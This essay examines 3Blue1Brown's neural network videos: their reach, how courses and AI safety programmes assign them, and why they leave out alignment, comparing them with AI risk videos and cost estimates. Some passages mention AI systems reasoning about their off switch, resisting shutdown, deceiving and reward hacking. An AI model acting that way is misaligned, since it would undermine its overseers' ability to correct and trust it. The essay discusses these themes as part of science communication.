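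3Blue1Brown released its first neural network video on 5 October 2017. Eleven days later a blog post, *Neural Networks 101* (2017), recommended a 3Blue1Brown video on the subject, presumably this one, and put its views at over a quarter of a million. By spring 2026 the first video had 22,474,702 views, so about 99% of them came after those first eleven days.

*Top videos*, a ranking of talks and explainers about language models, has more recent view counts for three of the 2024 videos. Chapter 5 ranks first, ahead of a three-and-a-half-hour lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which has 8.4 million views.

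| Video | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, neural networks | 22.5 million | Spring 2026 |
| Chapter 5, GPT and embeddings | 11 million | August 2026 or later |
| Short introduction to language models | 7.1 million | August 2026 or later |
| Chapter 6, attention | 4.4 million | August 2026 or later |

Chapter 6 came out six days after chapter 5 but has 40% as many views, so most people who watched chapter 5 probably didn't watch chapter 6. Viewers who stop after chapter 5 miss some of Sanderson's most useful warnings, including that the behaviour of a real attention head is hard to parse. The eight-minute short introduction covers both human feedback and the difficulty of explaining a model's predictions, and it has reached more people than chapter 6.

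Each play of a video counts as a view, so a student who watches chapter 6 three times before an exam adds three views, while a lecturer who shows it to 200 students adds one. The count also excludes people who watch elsewhere. YouTube isn't available in China, and Sanderson writes that a small team of volunteers posts the videos with translations on the Chinese site Bilibili. People also watch the short introduction at the Computer History Museum. View counts also don't measure whether viewers understood anything.

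Many of the viewers are students. When Sanderson spoke at UC Santa Cruz in February 2026, the hall was full and dozens of people stood outside, even though it was raining heavily and the organisers had less than 48 hours to arrange the talk. Pedro Fernando Morales-Almazan, the mathematics professor who had persuaded him to come, told UC Santa Cruz that a generation of students was "raised on" his visualizations. Morales-Almazan was praising his own guest, but the course lists support his claim.

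### What courses assign

3Blue1Brown's four 2017 videos about a small digit-reading network appear in a wide range of teaching. The German learning platform KI-Campus offers them as a unit. Maths4DL's *Deep Learning explained*, from a British research programme on the mathematics of deep learning, recommends the first video as a beautiful explanation. The publisher Manning offers a free extended edition, Sanderson's *3Blue1Brown*, with assessments and explanatory chapters from its own books. Manning asks for introductory knowledge of machine learning, although Sanderson says in the first video that he assumes no background.

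Some courses are quite particular about which minutes to watch. Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets*, an assignment for the course CS 332, uses the 2017 playlist as its lecture and gives a stopping point for three of the four videos:

| Video | Full length | Stop at | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | 19:13 | 16:26 | 2:47 |
| Chapter 2 | 21:01 | 16:35 | 4:26 |
| Chapter 3 | 13:54 | 12:27 | 1:27 |
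| Chapter 4 | 10:18 | optional | |

The required parts add up to about 45 minutes. In chapter 1, the cut removes the acknowledgements and the conversation with Lisha Li about ReLU. WestGrid, a Canadian organisation that trains researchers in computing, gives the opposite instruction. WestGrid's *Video Artificial neural networks* tells students to keep watching after the acknowledgements because ReLU is "a really important function" and comes at the very end. Wellesley's students have to learn about it from someone else. (YouTube's current version of chapter 1 runs for 18:40, so the stopping point may now be slightly off.)

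The cut in chapter 2 is more relevant to safety. Wellesley's students stop five seconds before the part on practice and further resources, which starts at 16:40 in Curatube's outline of the video. They therefore miss Sanderson's recommendation of Chris Olah's blog and Distill, which both have work on interpretability. They also miss Li's discussion of memorisation, since 3Blue1Brown's description of the video places her contributions "at the end". But they do see the most instructive failure in the series, when Sanderson looks inside the trained network.

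An assignment in CSE 163, a data programming course at the University of Washington, covers only chapter 1 of 3Blue1Brown's neural network series. It asks students to think about questions such as why the network has ten outputs and how a node calculates its output from its inputs, and it lets them skim the sigmoid formula and a minute and a half about matrices. Another question asks for the intuition for why organising the nodes in layers helps. The video's answer is that one layer might detect edges and the next might combine them into shapes such as loops, but Sanderson explains in chapter 2 that this network doesn't work that way. Students who watch only chapter 1 may never see that correction, so they could answer the question correctly and still have a false belief about the network.

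CSE 163 can reasonably stop there because it needs an introduction to neural networks and doesn't have to explain what researchers find inside trained ones. Other courses assign more of the series. WestGrid's *Video What are neural networks?* set all four videos, 64 minutes in total, before the next meeting of a 2020 summer school, as preparation for writing networks in the programming library PyTorch. Shocklab's *Week 1*, part of a course on generative AI in research by Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, combines the first two chapters with the two on transformers and attention. Students start reading research papers in the second week.

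The 2024 videos also reach people who aren't studying computer science. Durham University's advice page, *Generative AI*, sends readers to the short introduction. The summer 2026 *Can Computers Think handout* from OLLI at UNT, a University of North Texas programme for older learners, suggests a second video that describes attention differently, which might make Sanderson's queries, keys and values clearer.

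None of these assignments includes a question about risk. If a teacher covers risk in another week with other material, a video that only explains how the models work leaves no gap in the course. People who find the same video on YouTube on their own have no course to provide that material.

### Preparation for AI safety courses

AI safety courses that use the series for technical background cover risk in their other weeks. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs a reading group that begins with an optional, self-paced week for people who don't know the basics. *Week 0* lists chapters 1 to 6, which take about two hours, as the main resource. It describes a solid understanding of them as "fully sufficient" for the week's two objectives, which are to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The list stops before chapter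 7, which has the closest connection to alignment research.

BlueDot Impact, a start-up that teaches free courses on AI safety, has used the series since at least 2023. The first two chapters took up about 40 of the 45 minutes of required material in *Unit 0* of its alignment course that year. *Unit 1* of its 2023 governance course, which is more about laws and institutions than code, required the same two chapters. Another version of the alignment course put them in a unit called "AI and the years ahead", whose optional reading includes a text on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in AI capabilities driven by AI itself.

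After the short introduction came out in November 2024, BlueDot Impact required it in later versions of its governance course and an introductory course, and chapter 1 is now optional in both. The short introduction takes less time and covers human feedback, which the 2017 chapters don't. It was probably a good change for people who mainly need to understand chatbots, though they no longer have to see a network fail in an interesting way.

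BlueDot Impact expects applicants to its current technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, to know roughly how developers train and fine-tune language models, and recommends its own two-hour course, AI Foundations, to anyone who doesn't. It designed AI Foundations for people with only high school maths who need to understand AI well enough to "evaluate the robustness of safety techniques". Safety courses have good reason to teach how models work, because you can't judge whether a penalty in the training objective will restrain a model if you don't know what a training objective is.

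ARENA, a bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety research, also had an optional first week on neural network fundamentals in January 2026, so the need to teach these basics is common even if the materials differ. Sanderson's other series help too. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, on the website of the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, recommends 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra and calls for a deep understanding of vector spaces as geometric objects. Nanda later helped Sanderson by talking with him about what became chapter 7.

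The series therefore helps people get into safety work, at least those who have already signed up for a course. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, though not all of them took a course with these videos. The course lists can't show whether the series ever made anyone worry about AI. People who join an alignment reading group presumably already have some interest in alignment, and Sanderson's videos teach them the mathematics they were missing.

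### Intellectual candy

In 2020, Sanderson was less sure than these teachers that people learn something from his videos. In his second interview with Lex Fridman, he described what people call the Feynman effect, after the physicist Richard Feynman. Everything in Feynman's lectures makes perfect sense while you listen, but a week later you can't recall what gave you the insight. Sanderson saw a risk that his own videos do the same and are at best "intellectual candy", which gives viewers a glimpse of what it feels like to understand. He said viewers won't retain the material unless they do something active, such as solving problems, reinventing the idea for themselves or using spaced repetition to remember what the terms mean.

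Fridman wondered whether interactive versions would help. Sanderson agreed that he should make some, but he wasn't very hopeful. Many of his friends make interactive explanations, and they have found from their data that only "a small sliver" of users really experiment. Most change the example a little to see what the author had in mind. He thinks a video can offer most of the same benefit if its maker experiments first and then picks the best story to tell. He may be right about the benefit most people get from interactives, but following someone else's experiment is still watching, so a video doesn't solve the problem he had just described.

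Homework works better, because students who wouldn't experiment for fun will answer questions for a course. By Sanderson's own standard, CSE 163's list of questions and Manning's assessments are useful. But a student can answer "why ten outputs?" by remembering one sentence. A better exercise would give students three inputs, three weights and a bias and have them calculate the neuron's value, or ask them before chapter 2 to predict what the trained weights will look like.

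View counts and praise don't show how much people learn, because viewers who enjoyed a video but learned little would also like it and recommend it to friends. Measuring learning would require testing people some time after they watched. A useful question would be whether the digit network's hidden layers detect edges. Anyone who says yes has remembered the animation suggesting that they might but forgotten the result that they don't, which would be a bad sign for viewers' grasp of how opaque these systems are.

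### A mathematician who tried it himself

Jeff Edmonds, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, did roughly what Sanderson recommends. In *Random Superposition* (2024), he writes that he got excited when he learned from "3brown2blue" that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. He must mean chapter 7, which had come out less than three months earlier. He followed its reference to *Toy Models of Superposition*, didn't find his own thoughts there, and wrote them up as a four-page draft.

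Elhage and colleagues let small networks learn the direction for each feature. Edmonds chooses the directions at random, which makes it possible to prove things about them. Suppose there are n possible features, of which at most k are active at once. How many dimensions, m, does a vector need for someone to work out which features are active?

He finds the minimum number of binary digits by counting. There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to choose 10 active features from a million. A list of m binary digits can take 2^m values, so it needs at least 178 digits to give each choice its own value. Doubling the number of active features to 20 nearly doubles the minimum, to 338. Keeping 10 active but increasing the number of possible features to a billion raises the minimum only from 178 to 278.

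Edmonds then proves that random directions followed by a ReLU can recover the features with a small error when m is proportional to k log n. The minimum grows at the same rate, so he concludes that m = Θ(k log n), meaning that the two agree up to a constant factor. The match is a little looser than it looks, because his minimum counts binary digits while his vectors contain real numbers, each of which can hold more than one digit.

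He also neatly explains why the small networks stored some features in opposite pairs. If two features are each active with probability p and point in opposite directions, the ReLU recovers either one perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active, they cancel and the network misses both, which gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2p². If the network stores only one of the features, the expected error is p. Storing both is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.1, for example, the expected error is 0.02 with both stored and 0.1 with only one.

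This probably doesn't count as a contribution to safety research. Edmonds describes his results as "likely not new", notes that the paper by Elhage and colleagues already cites work containing the first one, and asks for co-authors who could run experiments and find out where the draft fits in the literature. But he worked out part of a subject for himself after watching a video about it, and he checked his answers. His last calculation implies that opposite pairs should help only if m is at least 2n²/k. For a network with 20 features, two of them active, that would be 400 dimensions, but the small networks had used opposite pairs with only five. He concludes that "there must be something wrong with this analysis."

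## Why the series explains mechanism and not alignment

Sanderson doesn't seem to have said why his neural network series leaves out alignment. He may never have decided to leave it out, since a teacher explaining one topic doesn't need a reason to skip another. Several explanations are still plausible, and his other work and other people's videos provide some evidence about most of them.

### A channel about mathematics

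The simplest explanation is that 3Blue1Brown is a mathematics channel. On his website, Sanderson describes it as "focused on explaining math visually" and writes that his goal is always to make more people love math, for its usefulness or its beauty. Unlike the question of whether governments should slow AI down, neural networks suit this goal because they are built from linear algebra and calculus, the subjects of two of his other series.

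He also advises makers of educational videos to know their genre. Some creators play a student documenting their own learning, some are experts or teachers, and others are journalists summarising recent breakthroughs. He warns that what works for one may not work for another. His lessons are a teacher's, and a video about how worried people should be about AI would be closer to journalism.

But a mathematics channel can cover dangerous things. In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, Sanderson published *Simulating an epidemic*, in which he uses a simple model of dots infecting each other to test how isolating the sick or limiting travel changes the result. Reward hacking also has simple models; the crashing-program example needed only a softmax and a few made-up scores. So the channel's purpose is a good explanation for why Sanderson gives no odds of an AI takeover, but a poor one for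 why he doesn't show how RLHF can fail.

The age of the series explains the omission of alignment even less. The 2017 chapters came out five years before ChatGPT, when a lesson on reading digits had no obvious connection to a chatbot's behaviour, but Christiano and his colleagues had already published their work on learning from human comparisons. Chatbots were widely used by the time the 2024 chapters came out.

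### The chapter that never came

RLHF is missing mainly because the series stopped before the chapter that was supposed to cover it, which Sanderson and Sun had promised in writing. This doesn't explain why Sanderson made other things instead.

According to the posts in Sanderson's *3Blue1Brown mailing list*, he covered quantum computing in April 2025 and Laplace transforms, a tool for solving differential equations, in October and November. In between, he published five guest videos, including one on how AI video generators work and another on the AI that solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. So the channel still covered AI in 2025, but the training chapter didn't appear.

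Sanderson also chooses his topics slowly. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people assume the visuals take up most of his time, when a lot of it goes into "just deciding what's worth saying in the first place". In 2022 he planned a project about Évariste Galois, the French mathematician whose ideas led to group theory. He spent a year thinking about it and then shelved it, even though he obviously loves the subject. He wouldn't need a special reason to postpone a chapter on RLHF either.

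Even if the chapter had come out, it might not have mentioned anything that goes wrong in training. The short introduction from November 2024 explains RLHF without mentioning any such problems.

Sanderson may also feel unqualified to discuss alignment. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since he disclaims expertise on other subjects. Feeling unqualified can't be the whole explanation, because in 2020 he said much the same about GPT-3 and then learned enough to explain it. He could also have asked Neel Nanda, the safety researcher he talked to before making chapter 7.

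### Can an animation show alignment?

Attention has an exact formula that a computer can turn into a picture, but there is no formula for whether a future AI system will try to escape human control. Grant Sanderson, who makes the series, acknowledges that some topics don't suit visual explanation, but he hasn't said that alignment is one of them. Other people have made videos about AI risk, which show how they explain it.

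Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, makes videos almost entirely about AI safety. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he explains one of the main arguments with the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays far better than any person, but its whole world is the board. If its goal is to win and you want it to lose, the worst outcome is that you lose a game, and you can always turn it off because the switch isn't on the board. A more general system, whose world includes its developers and the switch, could reason about being turned off the way AlphaGo reasons about a move.

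An animator could show this by drawing the board and then zooming out to the room. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, offers another image that would be easy to draw. How well you steer a car hardly matters at five miles an hour but matters a great deal at 150, and he thinks an AI's goals likewise matter more as it becomes more capable.

The attention grid in chapter 6 shows the calculation the model performs, but the zoom from the board to the room illustrates an argument. The viewer still has to decide whether the argument is right, because a real system might never treat its off switch as part of the game.

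AI in Context is a YouTube channel that tells stories about AI risk. It is run by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd promise videos that "inform, entertain, and energize" people about the risks of advanced AI and what they can do about them. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the videos. The first long one, from 2025, retells AI 2027, a detailed forecast in which AI companies soon build superintelligence. The second is about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler.

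Messinger (2025), who manages the channel AI in Context, describes how its team works in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. They look for stories they can attach important technical points to, "rather than pure explainers". Writing the script takes three or four weeks and limits how many videos they can make. They film for about three days in a rented studio with a professional crew, and a round of editing can involve more than 200 comments. Messinger credits much of the success to the cinematic look, the emotional weight and Floyd's charm. Sanderson's lessons are mostly animation and his voice, so they have little of this.

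A story can hold people's attention without giving them a reason to believe it. Matt Reardon, whose critique Messinger links to, complained that the AI 2027 video didn't make an argument. The team seems to have shared this worry. 80,000 Hours writes that the third video, released in 2026, was meant to present at least one whole argument for the risk of losing control over AI. The video adapts the fictional scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and adds interviews with people who disagree about the book, including a former AI adviser to President Trump.

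The comments on the announcement show how hard AI risk is to explain. One person suspected that the video was too technical for a general audience. Another liked the production but couldn't follow why Sable, the AI in the story, released a virus, or how the virus stopped its competitors. A viewer with a similar question about the attention mechanism can go back to the formula for the answer. But in a story about a fictional superintelligence, the writers have to make up the missing step, and viewers can reasonably wonder whether a real one would do the same.

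The film *No One Understands Why AI Works* may be the closest thing to a 3Blue1Brown lesson that also covers risk. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released it in February 2026 (Barnett, 2026, *New video from Palisade Research*). Petr Lebedev, who made the film, wanted viewers to understand the phrase "AIs aren't programmed, they're grown". Sanderson and Sun make nearly the same point in their short introduction.

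The film gives much more background than most videos about AI safety. Summyt's *AI Is A Massive Problem. Here's Why*, an automatic summary of what appears to be the same film under another title, lists multi-layer networks, backpropagation, transformers and next-token prediction. The film then moves on to models that resisted being shut down or behaved deceptively, and to the possibility that AI could improve itself. The technical topics are also the main ones in Sanderson's series, so the film shows that a single video can cover them and go on to discuss risk.

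So alignment can be shown on a screen, but most of these videos rely on stories, analogies or examples because there is no calculation of the danger to show. That could well put off someone who likes to build explanations out of mathematics. Reward hacking is an exception, because the calculation exists and could be animated as the penalty changes. Sanderson also doesn't insist on settled results, since he included superposition in chapter 7.

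### Views, costs and what they measure

People clearly do want to watch videos about AI risk, so a lack of interest isn't a reason to avoid the subject either. The team behind AI in Context expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had nearly two million within a week, according to 80,000 Hours, and 8.9 million by December 2025. It has since passed 10 million, which puts it close to chapter 5, the most popular of Sanderson's 2024 videos. The MechaHitler video had 2.7 million views in December 2025 and has passed 3 million.

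The topic helped. Messinger notes that a BBC video about AI 2027 was also unusually successful, and that one by Mithuna Yoganathan, an established science teacher on YouTube, did 8.1 times as well as her average. Yoganathan has since started making videos about AI safety, a subject Sanderson hasn't taken up.

Technical detail doesn't necessarily drive viewers away either. Some of Miles's videos had close to a million views by May 2021, and he thinks people overestimate how much they have to simplify. Much like Sanderson, he wants each video to be the best one on its subject, so he works slowly and sometimes throws away a half-finished video. A slow, careful creator can therefore cover risk, though it helps that risk is Miles's only subject.

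Videos about risk are also fairly cheap for the attention they get. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to measure what donors get for their money, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for health programmes. They divided the estimated minutes people spent watching each channel by its cost, including unpaid work. The last two rows of this table use Messinger's later totals for AI in Context.

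| Use of the money | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|
| Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 |
| Paid promotion of an existing YouTube video | about 8 |
| Paying people the average global income to watch | 10 |
| Robert Miles's channel | 32 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | 144 |
| AI in Context on AI 2027 | 525 |

The figures are rough. Abramovitch and Chen knew of about $300,000 in grants for Miles over three years, assumed that he had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, and estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing. Messinger counts about $160,000 for AI in Context's first video and $174,000 for its second, with 450 hours of staff time in each. The advertising figures leave out the cost of making the video.

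Abramovitch and Chen then multiply the minutes by three judgments: how valuable the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how far the donor agrees with the message. They conclude that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. The result depends heavily on the judgments. They rate Miles's audience at 12, where an average person is 1, and use his videos as the standard for conveying a message. If the donor fully agrees with him, his 32 minutes per dollar become about 380. If they had rated his audience at 4, as they rated the audience of the animation channel Rational Animations, he would get about 126, which is below the range for a good channel.

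One creator complained that this gap was too large and said Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest. Abramovitch replied that he had asked about 50 people and all of them named Miles. Three had told him they work in AI safety because of the videos. This is better evidence of influence than a view count, but it comes from people who already know about AI safety and leaves out viewers who found the videos boring or annoying.

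The same creator also disputed the numbers for his own short videos, calculating 389 adjusted minutes per dollar where Abramovitch and Chen had 18. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count weeks he worked before he had a grant. He also thought they were much too generous to podcasts, because they assumed people watch a third of each video, whereas his most popular podcasts average 12%.

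*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts much of the method but argues that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. Messinger also acknowledges that her team doesn't have good data on who watches or whether it changes what they do. She guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. At 11 cents per hour watched, the AI 2027 video therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of one hour of reading. She thinks even the higher figure is acceptable compared with the charity's other programmes.

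### Who pays for 3Blue1Brown

A more suspicious explanation is that someone who pays for the channel would rather not hear about AI risk. The funding is partly public.

Viewers pay for some of 3Blue1Brown's work through Patreon, a site for supporting creators directly. The channel's home page asks people to consider joining if the lessons are worth as much to them as a textbook or a course. Supporters see new videos early, and Sanderson uses their feedback to refine the final version. This gives them more say over the content than most viewers have, but they comment on drafts he has already chosen to make.

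The description of 3Blue1Brown's first neural network chapter includes a request for Patreon support and a credit to Amplify Partners, Lisha Li's employer at the time, for "additional funding".

Jane Street, a trading company, announced in *We're sponsoring SoME3* that it was sponsoring the third Summer of Math Exposition, a contest for mathematics videos that Sanderson runs with James Schloss. The post also mentions that the company had sponsored one of his videos some years before. In June 2026, an advertisement on the Dwarkesh Podcast stated that Jane Street sponsors 3Blue1Brown and that Sanderson had just recorded an interview with some of its employees.

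This looks inconsistent with Sanderson's website, where he writes that he doesn't do "brand integrations or sponsorships in videos". But he also writes there that he has recruiting partnerships, and Jane Street has one. The advertisement may refer only to that partnership, and the sponsored video may be older than the policy.

The recruiting partners appear on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which he compares to a campus career fair. In October 2026 it had eight:

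| Partner | What it does |
|---|---|
| Jane Street | Trading |
| 0xPARC | Expanding what computers are capable of |
| Doppel | AI defence against digital threats |
| MatX | Chips for large language models |
| Luminal AI | Software that runs AI models more efficiently |
| BEAM | Education in science and mathematics |
| Oklo | Power and nuclear fuel |
| Exa | Search |

The list of partners changes: the payments company Stripe had a page there in March 2026, titled *Opportunities for the 3b1b audience*, but wasn't among the partners in October. Sanderson's team writes that it mainly cares whether a company's technical staff love working there.

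Some of these companies sell things that AI developers need, and one sells protection against AI misuse. None of the companies that build the leading language models is on the October list. Nothing public suggests that any funder has asked Sanderson to include or leave out anything. The dates don't point to funder influence either, since chapter 7 was already more than a year old in December 2025, when he used his newsletter to look for companies that wanted to recruit.

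Channels about AI risk have funders too, and those funders want the subject covered. Miles lives on Patreon donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and he is grateful that both let him work without chasing views. Rational Animations told Abramovitch and Chen that it had spent about $4.4 million, much of it from foundations concerned about AI. This money makes the channels possible but doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the same standard should apply to Sanderson.

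Finally, he may not think AI risk is the most important thing to explain. The only evidence for this is the omission itself, which fits other beliefs equally well. He might think the risk is serious but that Miles and others explain it better than he would, or he might think about it often and prefer to keep it out of his lessons.

### Does a popular teacher owe viewers more?

The omission could still be a mistake, even if the reasons for it are mostly ordinary. Sanderson sees being a trusted curator of ideas as part of his job. A critic could argue that if he spends hours on how language models work and no time on how their training goes wrong, viewers who trust his choices may conclude that the second subject is less important or less solid.

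Miles says people credit a book for an idea they got from a video about the book, because the book sounds better. This suggests that videos influence people more than they admit, so a lot of what people believe about AI probably comes from YouTube. For some of them, the 2024 chapters will be the most careful explanation they ever see.

A partial explanation can also mislead. Some people who commented on the AI 2027 video dismissed it, saying that language models are just "prediction tools" and so can't become superintelligent. It's unclear whether any of them had watched Sanderson, and he doesn't draw that conclusion. But someone who had learned only that a model predicts the next token could easily draw it. They would have to learn elsewhere that developers also train models to earn rewards on long tasks, and that a good enough predictor may need abilities that the word "prediction" doesn't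 suggest.

Sanderson thinks a good explanation can include things that are "a little bit wrong", as long as the teacher corrects them along the way. His three sentences on RLHF are a useful simplification. The correction belongs in the training chapter, which viewers have been waiting for since 2024.

The best defense of the series is that no explanation is complete. A chemistry teacher can explain combustion without discussing arson, and students who understand combustion are better at judging fire risks. Sanderson tells viewers that he will explain how neural networks work, and he does. If he had spent the time on warnings, the videos would contain less of the explanation that safety courses rely on.

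The critic could rightly answer that a chemistry student has other teachers, while someone who finds chapter 5 on YouTube may not. That is a reason for someone to explain AI risk, but it doesn't follow that Sanderson has to. Palisade Research and AI in Context now explain it to large audiences.

It is harder to say whether they reach the same people. Messinger believes most of her viewers wouldn't have found 80,000 Hours otherwise, but she doesn't know who they are. A viewer who distrusts organisations that exist to warn about AI might listen to a mathematics teacher who has never campaigned for anything. Barnett writes that Palisade's film was designed not to feel like typical AI safety communication, so its makers apparently saw the same problem.

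Sanderson has this credibility partly because he doesn't campaign, and he could lose some of it if he started. Viewers called both AI in Context videos fear-mongering. Viewers of the second also complained that Floyd was too soft on Musk, too hard on him, or "woke". Someone who came to 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra might react the same way to campaigning and then trust the linear algebra less.

The risk is real but probably small. Of the people who rated the AI 2027 video, 97.3% liked it. They had chosen to watch a video about superintelligence, so they aren't a fair sample of Sanderson's audience, but the figure is no evidence that the public resents the subject.

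More importantly, he could explain reward hacking without taking a position on how likely an AI takeover is or what governments should do. He could show a model's reward rising while its answers get worse, which would be the same kind of lesson as the digit network's mistake with random noise.

It is uncertain how much good this would do, and a few minutes on reward hacking in a lesson about matrices might change very little. When a commenter who works in animal advocacy asked Messinger what her team was trying to achieve, she replied that they hadn't settled on a measure and so didn't know how much impact they were having. Animal advocacy similarly has many documentaries but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

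But those few minutes would still be worth including, because they would make the explanation of training more accurate. That is a much better reason than a general duty to warn people, and it fits what Sanderson says the channel is for. It doesn't justify covering the odds of catastrophe, since he has no special knowledge of them and could only repeat the estimates of people like Christiano. He could put links under the video for viewers who want to go further, as he did in 2017.
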